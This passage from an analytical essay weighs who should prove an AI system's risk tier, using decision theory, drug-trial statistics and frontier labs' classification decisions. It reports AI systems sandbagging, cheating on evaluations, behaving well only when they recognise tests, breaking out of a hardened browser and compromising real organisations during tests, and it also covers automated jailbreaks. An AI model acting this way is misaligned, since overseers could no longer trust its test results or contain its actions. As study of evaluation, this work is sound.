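If 80% of low-risk systems win exemptions, rebuttal is no longer worthwhile once more than 26% of high-risk systems win them too. If only 10% of high-risk systems win exemptions, rebuttal is no longer worthwhile when fewer than about 44% of low-risk systems do. One wrongly exempted ranker cancels the savings from 20 correctly exempted formatters. A rebuttal procedure that exempts every system is worse than classifying systems as low-risk by default, because providers also pay for the paperwork.

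In the case with only 10 high-risk systems, the same procedure would cost €20.9 million. That is less than a high default without rebuttal would cost, but more than the €10 million cost of a low default. Even a perfect procedure couldn't cost less than a low default, since the evidence alone would cost €10 million.

The EU's exemption for listed uses is much cheaper for providers than the one in this example. If the written assessment costs €500 and every low-risk provider uses it, the assessments cost €0.5 million in total and no low-risk system stays in the high tier. The exemption then saves money as long as fewer than 45 of the 100 high-risk providers also exempt themselves. Their decision depends on how likely they think an authority is to check.

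A low default can also do better if the regulator finds some of the high-risk systems. To match the €29 million total, the regulator would have to find at least 71 of the 100 before they did harm, even if investigations were free and it never classified a harmless system as high-risk by mistake.

### Kaplow on evidence, deterrence and chilling

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that the consequences of mistakes should determine how strong evidence has to be. He points out that nobody would decide on surgery or chemotherapy by asking only whether the patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease. A doctor also considers how much the treatment would help a sick patient and hurt a healthy one. Yet courts decide most civil cases on a 50% rule, and Kaplow finds remarkably little argument for it.

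For decisions about future conduct, such as licences and drug approvals, he multiplies the number of harmful applicants by the likelihood that each would produce evidence of a given strength and by society's gain from stopping one. He does the same for harmless applicants, using the loss from stopping one. The first two factors give the odds that an applicant is harmful, and the third corresponds to *L* or *C*, so his rule is another form of the cutoff formula. In his driving test example, an examiner should demand better evidence of safety from someone who will carry hazardous substances than from an ordinary driver.

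In this model the default is "immaterial", because the decision-maker compares the evidence with the same threshold whatever the default is. This challenges both sides of the AI debate, since a regulator with good evidence and the right cutoff would reach the same decision whether the law formally put the burden on the developer or on the regulator. The default matters when evidence is missing, because it gives one side a reason to gather it. Kaplow mostly sets aside the problem of missing evidence.

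He does note that the cost of applying affects who applies. In the rebuttal example, a low-risk provider has an 80% chance of avoiding €50,000 in costs, so spending €10,000 to apply makes sense. If the high tier would also cost a high-risk provider €50,000, its 10% chance of exemption is worth only €5,000, less than it would spend on applying. If none of the high-risk providers applied, the total would fall from €29 million to €18 million. But the maker of a ranker that expected to lose €200,000 in sales in the high tier would still apply, since a 10% chance of exemption would be worth €20,000.

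Most of Kaplow's article is about penalties for past acts, where the standard of proof matters because people anticipate it. Requiring less evidence for a penalty deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones. Some decisions about future conduct also affect earlier behaviour. Kaplow's example is drug companies, which may do less research if they expect regulators to reject the result. In such cases, he would add these effects to both sides of the calculation.

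Over-classification could cost much more than the compliance work if it leads firms to drop useful products. Suppose the formatter's maker expects a profit of €40,000, and small employers would save time worth €200,000 more than they pay for the product. Duties that cost €50,000 would make the firm drop it, and society would lose €240,000. If losses of that size were typical, the cutoff would rise to about 19%, and a low default would be cheaper even if 100 in 1,000 systems were high-risk.

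Deterrence works in the other direction, because a high tier that is expensive and hard to avoid gives the ranker's maker a reason to build something less risky, such as a searchable database that leaves the ranking to recruiters. An easy exemption removes that reason and may attract more makers of risky tools. The number of high-risk systems therefore depends partly on the rule, so a regulator cannot choose a default by counting them once.

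### The best error rate for a drug trial

Economists have made a similar calculation for medicines. Regulators conventionally design drug trials so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be to do patients the least harm overall. The result was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual figure, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

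Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version with the same title. They estimated how much each disease harms a typical American patient, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the number of deaths it causes and the disability of those who live with it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They scored the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07 by the same method, and used that score as the harm of giving a patient a useless drug. They assumed that, before its trial, a drug had an even chance of working.

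A larger trial makes fewer mistakes, but it gives more people a drug that may be useless and delays a good drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo therefore chose the size of the trial and the pass mark together. The best trial for pancreatic cancer had 1,027 patients in each group, and 27.9% of ineffective drugs would pass it. For prostate cancer, the best trial had 2,414 patients in each group, and 1.2% would pass. The rates for most other diseases were in between, including 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 3.25% for ischaemic heart disease.

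Under the cutoff formula, with the loss values used for these results, a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug once its chance of working, given the trial data, exceeds 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%. For prostate cancer the cutoff is about 58%. The maker bears the burden of proof in both cases, but it needs much weaker evidence when patients have few alternatives. By the same reasoning, an AI tool that reads X-rays should face an easier test where there are no radiologists than in a well-staffed hospital.

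They also worked backwards to find a disease for which the conventional 2.5% would be best. If the trial had a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, that disease would have about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied.

The pattern in their results is more reliable than the exact percentages, because they used the same cost of side effects for every disease, although some cancer drugs are far more toxic than most medicines. They also assumed that a drug either works by a fixed amount or doesn't work at all. The conventional approach has nonetheless lasted. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first design method in the US regulator's new guidance still calibrates a trial to the rate at which ineffective drugs pass.

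### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator must decide once, with the evidence it has. If it can wait and learn more, and one of its options is irreversible, waiting has a value of its own. Economists call this quasi-option value, and the OECD credits the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) uses a two-period model of land development that applies equally well to software. Suppose a tool would bring €3 million in benefits this year. After that, it has a 90% chance of bringing another €20 million and a 10% chance of doing €60 million of damage instead. By next year, the regulator will know which of the two outcomes to expect.

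If the regulator allows the tool now and can't withdraw it later, the expected value is 3 + 18 − 6, or €15 million. If it waits a year, it gives up €3 million but can then refuse a harmful tool, so the expected value is €18 million. Waiting is better, even though the tool is probably safe and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Irreversibility doesn't always justify delay. If the first year's benefits were €8 million, allowing the tool at once would be worth €20 million, and waiting would be a mistake. In the original example, there would also be no reason to wait if the regulator could withdraw the tool before it did any damage, because allowing it now would then be worth €21 million.

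Which mistake does more harm matters mostly for the interim rule on systems whose risk tier is unsettled. An employer can stop using a flawed system for ranking job applicants, although that doesn't help the applicants it has already rejected. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The case for keeping a system off the market during an inquiry is therefore stronger for the downloadable model, even if both systems are equally likely to be high-risk.

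Regulation can be irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing effects. Permanent damage is a reason to regulate early, but a power station that has installed equipment to clean its emissions can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. In one of Pindyck's models, where all policy costs are sunk, greater uncertainty about future damage means the damage must be worse before it is worth regulating. Advocates of the precautionary principle usually draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty.

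The formatter's maker can't recover what it spends on high-tier documents either. When the compliance costs and the possible harm are both modest, it is unclear which is larger. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the permanent damage would be far greater than any wasted paperwork. That damage is harder to compare with the benefits lost when a strict rule keeps a model off the market.

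### Slow adoption or learning by doing

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the value of waiting across a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

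In their illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance would have fallen to about 8%. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

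Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

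In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough, while other sectors use it freely. Acemoglu and Lensman say their results support the EU's idea of stricter rules for high-risk uses, though the AI Act allows most of those uses once the provider meets its duties. Their remedy also doesn't require developers to prove anything, because the evidence accumulates simply as time passes.

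The economist Joshua Gans objects to that last assumption, that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2025) calls this "lab learning" in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He thinks many harms appear only when people use a system. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. If he is right, delaying adoption postpones both the harms and the evidence about them.

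A small example based on his model shows the difference. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each. A regulator would not allow it, since the expected value in each period is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2. But if using it in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, the regulator can stop its use before the second. Ignoring discounting, the total expected value is then −0.2 + 0.7 × 1, or 0.5, so the technology is worth trying.

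This works because the regulator can stop adoption. Gans finds that when adoption is permanent, the chance to learn should make an optimistic regulator more cautious, as in the model he criticises. A pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise refuse the technology, may do better to allow a little of it to learn from.

Fisher and Hanemann had considered much the same problem in 1985. They accepted that the case for waiting weakens if only development can produce the information. But they thought scientists could usually study environmental damage without letting the development go ahead, and that even where they couldn't, the amount of development needed still mattered. For example, a few test wells may show whether there is oil under the sea without anyone having to build the whole oilfield.

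For the ranker, a pilot with a few employers could reveal whether recruiters read past the top five names, which its maker can't learn from a test on stored CVs. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends such small experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention trying the technology in a few sectors as a subject for later research, so they are closer to him in practice than their models suggest. A pilot is less attractive when a single user might build a weapon, because a small trial could miss that danger or cause it.

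### The missing numbers

None of the inputs to these calculations is well known for AI. The drug researchers could take their estimates of harm from a national study of how much each disease harms Americans, but nobody has a similar table for recruitment software, or a count of how many tools on the EU's list are truly high-risk. Nobody knows how often low-risk and high-risk systems would win exemptions either, because the EU's high-tier duties for listed uses have not started. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values in their model.

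*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that, before the AI Act became law, the European Commission estimated that the high-risk duties would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a system. A separate study for the Commission put the figure at up to 17%. For a tool that costs €500,000 to develop, *C* would then be between €30,000 and €85,000. With *L* at €1 million, the cutoff would be between about 3% and 8%. But the duties have changed since then, and the estimates leave out the value of products that firms abandon.

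*L* is harder to estimate, and the cutoff is very sensitive to it. With *C* at €50,000, the cutoff is 33% if *L* is €100,000 and 0.5% if *L* is €10 million. Estimating *L* requires knowing both how much harm high-risk systems do and how much of it the high-tier duties would prevent. If the duties were mostly paperwork, *L* could be close to zero or even negative, and there would be little reason to put anything in the high tier.

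A few very harmful systems could also distort any estimate based on a sample. Suppose that 99 of 100 high-risk systems would each cause a net loss of €100,000, and one would cause a loss of €90.1 million. The average loss would be €1 million. Researchers who studied 20 of the 100 at random would have an 80% chance of missing the worst one. If they missed it, they would estimate *L* at €100,000 and the cutoff at 33%, and wrongly recommend a low default for a group in which 10% of the systems are high-risk.

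A regulator can classify some systems without precise figures. Under any of these cutoffs, the ranker belongs in the high tier if it is almost certainly high-risk, and spam filters belong in the low tier if only one in a thousand is high-risk. The missing figures matter most for systems like the formatter, where a 5% chance of high risk might be above the cutoff or well below it.

The high tier's requirements also matter for frontier models, because misclassifying one in either direction could have enormous costs. If the tier requires only tests and reports, *C*, the cost of classifying a safe model as high-risk, is small compared with the damage from a catastrophe, and even a tiny chance of one justifies a high default. But if the developer can't meet the requirements and has to abandon the model, *C* includes everything the model would have been worth. Suppose a safe model would bring benefits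 of €10 billion and a dangerous one would cause a net loss of €1 trillion. A rule that amounts to a ban would then be worthwhile only if the model had more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Experts disagree about that probability by far more than a factor of ten.

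## Whether developers can show low risk and regulators can check

Most of the missing numbers would have to come from tests. Showing through tests that a system can fail is much easier than showing that it almost never does, so proving low risk usually takes more evidence than proving high risk.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the CV formatter's maker has to show that its tool drops a section from fewer than 1 in 10,000 CVs. It runs *n* CVs through the tool and finds no dropped sections. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The maker can rule out any rate that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small *p*,

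*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

A tool that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If the formatter drops a section from only 1 in 100,000 CVs, a tenth of the allowed rate, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests. With one failure, the maker needs about 47,000 tests in total to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

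A regulator who has to prove that a bad tool exceeds the limit needs less evidence. If the formatter drops a section from 1 in 1,000 CVs, 3,000 tests have about an 80% chance of producing two or more failures. A tool exactly at the limit would have less than a 4% chance of failing that often, so two failures would give the regulator a strong case with a tenth of the tests. This advantage disappears if the tool is only slightly worse than the limit. At 1 failure in 5,000, the regulator would need well over 30,000 tests.

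Nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, so developers test whether a model has the abilities needed to cause one and whether safeguards would prevent it. Showing that a model meets the thresholds Wasil and colleagues suggested, such as 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, would therefore depend on a chain of judgments as well as on test results.

### Why AI strains the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose the formatter's maker produces its 30,000 CVs by changing names and dates in 300 templates. If failures depend on the template, the 30,000 CVs amount to only about 300 independent tests, and the maker can rule out only failure rates above 1%.

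Uses also change after the tests. If the maker tested the tool on typed CVs, but 2% of the CVs a new customer receives are scans, and the tool garbles half of those, the failure rate for that customer is at least 1%, a hundred times the limit. A substantial update may make the old tests irrelevant.

Language models can react to differences that people would ignore. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark, each written in 20 ways that differed in details such as punctuation and capital letters, and collected 35,200 responses. Most models' safety scores varied by at least five percentage points with the wording, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20.

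Those models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may vary less. But Stanovsky and colleagues argue more generally that a language model's good score in one set of conditions guarantees little about how it will do in another. They contrast this with crash tests, where a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at a lower speed, because engineers know which variables matter. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models. Stanovsky and colleagues would sort AI systems by what people use them for instead of by test scores, much as the EU does for listed uses.

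Attackers are a further problem because they don't choose inputs at random. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, someone who can automatically try 30,000 prompts will probably find one. They can then reuse it or post it online, so a rare failure can be repeated thousands of times. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an automated technique for generating "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests.

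OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding within ten. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to stop attackers. Still, the refusal rate alone is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker can do.

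Testers may also fail to discover what a model can do. AISI found in 2026 that AI agents scored higher on capability tests when they were allowed more computation, so a developer who ends a test early can make a model look weaker than it is, even unintentionally. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have had too little time or the wrong tools. This weakens the "inability argument" (that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm), which Buhl and colleagues considered the easiest kind of safety case.

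Wasil and colleagues raised the most awkward possibility, that a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 of every 100 real cases but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests would suggest a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and running more of them would narrow the margin of error around that figure without correcting it.

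AI agents can already learn a good deal about their surroundings. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, an agent inside an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Models can also look less capable than they are by deliberately underperforming, which is called "sandbagging". A developer that wants to prove its model lacks a capability may therefore first have to prove that the model wasn't sandbagging, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this.

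### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a more formal version of the developer's burden, borrowed from aviation, where the most critical functions may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A regulator would first publish an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then test the system and could deploy it only if an upper bound on its failure rate was below the published rate.

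The method estimates how often a network will make mistakes from its confidence scores, instead of simply counting failures. For a network that recognises pedestrians in photographs, the developer makes many slightly altered copies of one photograph, for example with added glare, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy. The developer then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake. The developer repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

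Assuming a normal distribution reduces the number of copies that need testing. Suppose the wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and a mistake requires 0.50. That is five standard deviations above the average, which a normal distribution exceeds about once in 3.5 million cases. A thousand copies could be enough to estimate the average and the spread, while counting failures would take about 10 million copies with no failures. But a thousand copies can't show whether the distribution is still normal that far from the average, where the failures are.

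Levy and Perl report that, on small networks of about 300 neurons, the method's estimates were within 1% of exactly calculated values and took less than 16 minutes. For a language model given text with typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points, but the formal guarantee didn't hold because the scores often weren't normally distributed. An error of 0.17 points is small when checking whether a model is right 94% of the time, but it is 17 times the entire failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 10,000.

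The margin for sampling error is a bigger problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, under which a margin of *t* at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 / *t*² photographs. Their worked example is a car's emergency braking system with the aviation limit of one in a billion. They note that the developer can calculate the necessary sample in advance but don't give the number. If the limit is a rate per photograph, the sample would be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million a second. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 230 million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that these bounds are very conservative, and a sharper inequality would need far fewer tests. They present the braking system as a proof of concept, not a test of a real product.

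The certificate also covers few of the problems that make AI hard to test. It excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, and it doesn't measure fairness. A ranker could therefore earn a certificate for scoring slightly altered CVs consistently, even if it marked women down every time. The method would suit the formatter better, since its failures are easy to define and mostly come from ordinary variation in layout, but other systems would be more dangerous to put in the wrong tier.

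The proposal's main strength is that the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, the developer pays for the tests, and anyone with access to the system can repeat them without examining its internal workings. A regulator could adopt this arrangement with a simpler statistical method, but it would first have to set a limit on acceptable risk, and according to Levy and Perl no major jurisdiction has done so.

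### How companies classify when they are unsure

Frontier developers have had to classify models under their own policies before the evidence was conclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, stricter than those on any of its earlier models. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

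Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at that time allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds, the most relevant of which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company thus put the burden of persuasion on those who wanted ordinary safeguards, at least for models near a threshold. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had met that burden.

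Anthropic still sold Opus 4 under the higher tier. It added classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. The classifiers needed some extra computation and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Over-classifying the model would therefore do far less harm than a weapon could, so the cutoff for the higher tier was very low. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

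OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later. It treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and explained in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It made the same decision for GPT-5 in August 2025, on the same grounds. It released both products with extra safeguards.

A harder case came in August 2026, when early tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking in OpenAI's policy. A model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter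 security controls. On 1 September, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra was Critical.

The pause worked like an interim rule, because it restricted the model on the basis of doubt, before anyone had proved its tier. Some of the later proof was quite direct. In one evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, and in another it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI nonetheless judged its own safeguards sufficient and released Astra in September, limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. Together, the doubt and the higher tier delayed the model by weeks.

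These decisions show that a company can let doubt count against its own product. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if the higher tier meant abandoning a model worth billions. The same executives usually decide what the evidence shows, whether the safeguards are good enough and when to release, so they also control how demanding the burden of persuasion is.

### The companies' current rules

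Anthropic has since moved away from tiers. In February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the tiered policy.

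Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and appears to be the latest, recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause various catastrophes. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't, but it commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. Safeguards it introduced provisionally have therefore become the minimum.

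The policy increases the burden of production. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Its chief executive and an internal safety officer make the final decision, but they need the board's approval if the argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies would create anyway. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and omits so much that the public can't judge it. Anthropic writes that outside bodies should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

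Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is an example of such an argument. The part about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The report lists reasons this could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. An outsider can dispute each step but cannot rerun the argument and get a pass or a fail, as they could with a count of dropped CV sections.

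AI may also come to produce much of the evidence about AI. Anthropic's policy asks for "very high evidentiary standards" when models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, because the models might manipulate the results. A regulator would have the same problem if it used a developer's model to check the developer's work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, still uses tiers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework gives little detail about which tests decide a model's tier or how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI has since added some procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release, but the company still judges the result.

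### An outside test that supported the higher tier

In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's classification on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, never broke in. AISI said the results supported both Critical ratings, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

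Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of an ability, because they rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 78% on this network. Twelve failures in 12 runs would rule out only a success rate above about 22%, and a 22% rate would still be alarming for a tool that can be rerun for a few hundred dollars. An outside tester can therefore support a high risk tier with a few runs but would need many more to support a low one.

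The result is limited because the network had no human defenders responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models some access they should not have had. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the testers had disabled the safeguards that the public versions have. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for a tier based on capability, but it gives little evidence of how dangerous the product on sale is. A single network is also not the "many" real systems in OpenAI's definition, however often a model breaks into it.

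Irregular, another outside evaluator, got less uniform results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. If a law had defined the high tier by success in that category, GPT-6 Astra would have stayed below it.

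OpenAI had already put both models in its top tier, so it had no reason to dispute AISI's finding, and it gave AISI versions without safeguards. A regulator trying to prove that a developer had rated a model too low might not get that access unless the law required it. Models whose weights anyone can download are easier to check. AISI has tested several Chinese ones and found in 2026 that two of the best performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

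Tests can also take a long time to prepare. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, but AISI and a security firm took five months to design, build and secure the network. AISI's chief executive had expected it to last "for a lot longer". Two models now succeed every time, so AISI can't use the network to tell whether their successors are more capable and will need a harder test.

Testing AI systems can cause harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In another case, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. If meeting the burden of proof requires more tests of this kind, whoever runs them will need a secure facility, which a small regulator may not have.

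### What each burden rewards

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is to check. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies this with an economic model in which a company pays for research on its product and an evaluator decides whether to approve it. The company gains from any approval, while the evaluator wants to approve only good products. As results gradually arrive, both update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company stops its research if the estimate falls too low, and the evaluator approves the product if it rises high enough.

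The evaluator doesn't pay for the research, so it is tempted to keep asking for more. A company that expects this will give up earlier, and some good products will never reach approval. The evaluator can do better by committing in advance to a standard that makes the research worthwhile. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society is better off if the company decides when to stop the research.

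The formatter shows how a stricter standard can produce less evidence. Suppose a person has to compare each reformatted CV with the original, at €2 per CV. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about €60,000 of testing, more than the €40,000 profit the maker expects, so the maker would run no tests and drop the product. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would require only €6,000, so the maker would probably pay for the tests and everyone would learn something about the tool.

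In the basic model, the evaluator sees the results as they arrive, but real developers can often choose which ones to show. A tool whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If its developer can secretly run ten such series and submit the best one, the chance of having a series without failures to submit rises to 40%. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring developers to register tests in advance or hand over complete records, and by repeating some of the tests itself.

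There seems to be little direct evidence of how often AI developers select which test results to report, but an example from medical devices is suggestive. In 2010 the European Commission objected to a standard that let makers weigh the cost of reducing a risk, and the rules later excluded economic considerations. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that some consultants then advised makers to put any such analysis in a separate document. This was only advice, and it concerned costs rather than test results, but it suggests that a strict rule can change what companies write down without changing how they decide.

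Putting the burden on the regulator creates the opposite problem, because the developer may prefer not to know how risky its tool is. Suppose a tool has a 10% chance of being high-risk, a reliable test is available, and being in the high tier costs the developer €50,000. If tools start in the high tier, the developer has a 90% chance of avoiding that cost by testing, so the test is worth up to €45,000 to it. If tools start in the low tier and the developer must report what it finds, testing can only add to its costs, by €5,000 on average plus the price of the test. A duty to disclose results therefore discourages testing unless developers are also required to test.

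Developers have other reasons to test. Customers may ask for evidence, engineers need to find faults, and a company that learns about a danger early can fix it before someone sues. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results that make their models look dangerous, although for most of the time they have been doing so, no law put the burden of proof on them. But both companies are under intense public scrutiny, and a dangerous result can also advertise how capable a model is. The maker of a tool that ranks CVs faces little public scrutiny, and a bad result does little to advertise its product. If it learns that the tool marks older applicants down, that finding gives a regulator a reason to put the tool in a higher risk class and gives applicants a reason to sue.

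Legislators can weaken this incentive by requiring every maker of recruitment software to run a specified test and submit the result, even if the regulator still has to show high risk. A maker could then no longer protect its software from a high-risk classification by not testing it. This works for a known failure that a standard test can detect, but it is less useful for a frontier model, where much of the difficulty is choosing the test.

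### Systems that firms cannot classify

Even honest developers may not know which tier applies. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, which applied a draft of the AI Act to 106 AI systems used in businesses. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had expected a high-risk share of 5% to 15%.

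About 42 of the systems would have stayed in the default tier unless someone produced better evidence or clearer law. Many of these were hard to classify because the meaning of a listed category, such as critical infrastructure, was unclear, which testing could not have resolved. Clearer definitions would help in those cases more than moving the burden of proof.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The sample was not representative, and the institute used a text that legislators later changed, notably by adding the exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks. Those exemptions may have settled some unclear cases and created new ones. No newer count of comparable detail seems to exist, and the EU's register can't provide one yet because the duties for listed uses have not started. Chemical makers in the EU also classify many of their own products, and they have a much longer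 record of doing so.

There is similarly little information about the people who would check these classifications. The AI Act requires member states to report every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of the staff available to review exemptions. The UK offers a rough comparison for frontier models. In December 2025, a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the AI Security Institute (AISI) as having the largest testing team of any state-backed AI body. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, said it had tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years. That capacity may be adequate for a few large developers, but it would not be enough for thousands of recruitment, credit and education tools, even if each took far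 less time to review.

The fewer staff an authority has, the less a provider risks by falsely claiming an exemption. Suppose 2,000 providers claim exemptions and the authority can examine 50 of them a year, chosen at random. Each provider then has a 2.5% chance of being examined each year. If the ranker's maker gains €200,000 a year by staying in the low tier, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the fine is more than €8 million. An authority that used complaints and sales data to choose its cases could deter the maker with a smaller fine, but it would also have to prove that the maker had misclassified the ranker on purpose.

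## What happened when the burden shifted for chemicals

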